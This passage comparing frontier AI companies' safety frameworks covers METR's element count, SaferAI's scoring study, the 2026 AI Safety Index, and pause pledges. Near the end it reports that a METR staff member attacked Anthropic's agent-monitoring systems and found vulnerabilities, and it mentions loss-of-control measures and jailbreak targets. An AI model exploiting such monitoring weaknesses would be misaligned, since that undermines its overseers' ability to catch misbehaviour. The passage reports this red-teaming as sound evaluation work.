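New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 may have encouraged OpenAI to accept outside assessments, but regulators have much less to enforce when a promise is voluntary.

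SB 53 doesn't give anyone in California the power to block a release. It also holds each company mainly to its own promises, so a competitor that promises less faces weaker requirements. OpenAI's proposal for common limits and Amodei's proposal for federal legislation both address this problem. For example, a law could require every company to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, as Anthropic has chosen to do.

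## What outside reviewers found in the documents

METR has checked which provisions each company's published framework contains, researchers at SaferAI have scored the provisions, and the Future of Life Institute has graded the companies. Their results differ because a company can include a provision but word it weakly, and can then behave better or worse than it promised.

### METR's count of common elements

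In December 2025, METR updated its comparison of the twelve published frameworks, recording which of nine elements each one included. The comparison covers Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, as well as Amazon, Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI, the coding start-up Magic, South Korea's Naver, and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
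|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
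| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | None |

All twelve companies promise safeguards and some form of accountability, but fewer promise thorough testing or a halt. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds but don't commit to fully eliciting a model's capabilities, so a hurried test could wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold.

METR records only whether a framework contains each element. It gives Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a board and a trust, the same credit for accountability as Cohere, where the Chief Scientist makes the final decision. METR's count of elements is therefore more useful for finding what a framework lacks than for judging how good it is.

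### The study with 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how strong the same twelve companies' promises were. They did the study at SaferAI, using 65 criteria based on risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* had already proposed seven broad criteria, but SaferAI's are narrow enough for a company to see which missing sentence lowered its score.

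A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with little detail, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than "we may consider". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

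The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring provision on every criterion. These figures come from a 2026 revision of the study.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and tracing how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
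| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and setting thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and checks that they still work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company publishes | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Anthropic came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and Cohere 8%, the lowest of the twelve. The median was 18%, a third of the overall peer ceiling of 54%.

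Scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company had yet met. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. This is a conflict of interest, although the researchers disclose it and readers can check the reasons for G42's marks.

#### How the criterion on pausing works

One criterion covers what a company will do if its safeguards aren't good enough. For full marks, the company must promise to pause development or deployment until they are, describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and explain how it would withdraw a model already in use.

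OpenAI scored 50%. It promises to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities but doesn't discuss withdrawing a released model. Anthropic's version 2.2 also scored 50%, because it promised to pause training but used weaker language about deployment. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Cohere 0%.

METR counts Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave the company's provision only 10%. METR found no such conditions in xAI's document, while SaferAI gave xAI 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". That score looks generous, because OpenAI got the same for a much firmer promise.

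The weights are important too. This criterion makes up 20% of a section worth 65% of its dimension, and the dimension is worth 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25%

Critics consider the pledge one of the most important promises any of these companies made, but Anthropic's score of 50% on it contributed only about 1.6 points to its total of 34%. If Anthropic had deleted the pledge and changed nothing else, it would still have scored about 32%, well ahead of every company except OpenAI.

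The two reviews agree on which companies deserve credit for elicitation. The seven that METR credits are the only ones that SaferAI scored above zero, from 25% for Amazon to 90% for OpenAI. The reviews agree less on when to test. Four of the nine companies that METR credits for this scored 10% or less with SaferAI, because it wanted them to repeat tests both after a fixed time and after a fixed increase in training compute. OpenAI, which had dropped its fixed testing interval, scored 0%.

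#### The weakest areas

No company scored above 10% on looking for dangers it hadn't already listed. OpenAI's beta framework had a workstream for identifying new kinds of risk, but its current framework doesn't.

The companies also scored poorly on defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%. OpenAI specifies a size of harm, such as the death of thousands of people, but not the probability of it that the company would tolerate. A 1% chance per year would call for very different safeguards than a one-in-a-million chance, and the definition doesn't help staff choose between them. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for deployment safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed.

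Measures against loss of control had a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do. This is understandable because nobody has a proven method, but it leaves outsiders with no plan to assess.

All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. OpenAI has since accepted limits on what it can remove from Apollo's findings, but those limits are in a separate agreement rather than in its framework.

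#### Promises that became vaguer

The researchers also compared successive versions of two frameworks. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils that could be involved in decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

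Stelling and colleagues point out that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, readers can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it was badly designed or because the company wanted more freedom. They cite Anthropic's version 3 as a better-explained revision, even though it weakened the pledge to pause.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, lawsuits, whistleblowing rules and companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded nine companies. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged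 the grades.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |

The scores use an American scale on which an A is 4.0. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for preventing advanced AI from threatening humanity's survival. The Index does not cover Microsoft or Cohere. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing overall grades.

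Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which earned it a C+. Its score then fell to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary, and its grade dropped to a C. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. Meta's rise from 1.10 to 1.32 is more substantial.

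Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. A company with excellent security could still lose marks for not answering the institute's survey or not endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

#### The advice to individual companies

The reviewers want Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. The second recommendation is harder to carry out. If Anthropic set a threshold of 60% on a set of hacking tasks, for example, it would have to explain why attackers would start to gain dangerous help at that score rather than at 40% or 80%.

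The reviewers give OpenAI similar advice on thresholds and also recommend that it notify the authorities when a model crosses one. They want to end the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would turn the group's advice into a veto, but the leadership also appoints the group's members, so OpenAI would probably need to have the board appoint them instead to make the group independent.

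The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement, so they recommend clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. For Meta, they recommend measurable thresholds, audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, although METR says xAI's framework includes conditions for halting deployment.

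The Index also concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Mistral replied that the Index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is reasonable for safeguards such as monitoring, because Mistral publishes models that users can download and modify. But the reviewers' first recommendation to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, which Meta has done while releasing open models. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the survey.

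### Which results are out of date

METR and SaferAI both assessed Anthropic's version 2.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.0, and the 2025 frameworks of Meta and Microsoft. All four companies have since published newer versions, so of the results for the six companies, only those for OpenAI and Cohere still apply to current frameworks.

Meta would probably do better on some criteria now. SaferAI criticised it for not mentioning loss of control, which version 2 covers, and for limiting its promise to stop development to models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic's result is harder to predict, because it weakened its pledge to pause but added Risk Reports and outside reviews. METR's count might not change, since Anthropic still has conditions for delaying development, though they now depend on its competitors.

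The Index is more recent, but its evidence ends on 3 June 2026. It covers Meta's and Google DeepMind's April frameworks but not the attack on Hugging Face, Astra's Critical rating or the pauses that followed. In early December, it was still the latest edition on the Future of Life Institute's website.

### Good documents and poor conduct

A company can earn a good score for a promise it does not keep. In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. The framework xAI published the next month still earned 75%, the joint highest score in SaferAI's study, for promising to report its risks publicly. xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds from its draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests already exceeded those thresholds.

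At least six companies that made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not published a framework when SaferAI did its study.

Companies also sometimes do more than their documents require. Google DeepMind scored only 25% for public reporting because its framework didn't commit it to publishing system cards. A year later, it published a long report on Gemini 4 Argon that included outside tests. Anthropic and OpenAI paused training work in the summer of 2026 when their frameworks didn't clearly require it. Those pauses followed security failures, so they are weak evidence of sound practice beforehand, but reviewers could not have predicted them from the documents.

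Rankings depend on which evidence the reviewers use. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, which assessed only frameworks and penalised Google's discretionary wording. In the Index, which also covers tests, research and incidents, Google DeepMind is well ahead. Neither ranking certifies that a model is safe to use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes for the Index.

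Audits could provide better evidence of compliance, but that depends largely on what the auditor may examine. G42 promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's version 2.2 promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had completed a safety report on time without judging whether its conclusion was right.

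Direct tests of a company's systems can find problems that a procedural review would miss. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the test. It also had the highest-scoring framework, so a high document score does not rule out vulnerabilities in a company's systems.

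### Flexibility and precision

Companies' most persuasive reply to complaints about vague wording is that the science is too young for precise rules. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds this way, and Anthropic stopped specifying controls for future safety levels because it found that approach too rigid.

A precise rule can turn out to be wrong. A company might promise to add expensive protections once a model scores 60% on a virology quiz. If, two years later, every model scores 90% and biologists no longer think the quiz predicts danger, the company must pay for protections it considers useless or break its promise. Stelling and colleagues also cite an argument by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a high risk rating automatically stops a launch, staff have a reason to look for a lower one.

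Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be appropriate if a framework is mainly a tool for the company's own learning. They think flexibility is a bigger problem if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the document, as laws in California and the EU increasingly assume. They judge current frameworks to be better suited to learning than to accountability.

The case for flexibility supports changing a bad threshold, but not going without one. The company in the example could publish the 60% limit, replace it when the quiz stops being useful, and explain why. Outsiders could then criticise both the old limit and the reason for dropping it. Anthropic was able to list its own breaches of version 1.0 because that version contained deadlines and numbers.

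Immature science is also a much better excuse for some gaps than for others. Nobody can reliably calculate how much a new model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic, so a peer ceiling of only 39% for risk analysis is reasonable. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%, and banks have long used risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

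Some of those companies may have auditors they didn't mention. Amazon, for example, presumably has an internal audit department but scored 0% because its framework doesn't give that department a role. If the auditors already examine Amazon's frontier AI work, the company could add a sentence saying so. Otherwise, it could assign them the work without waiting for better tests of what models can do.
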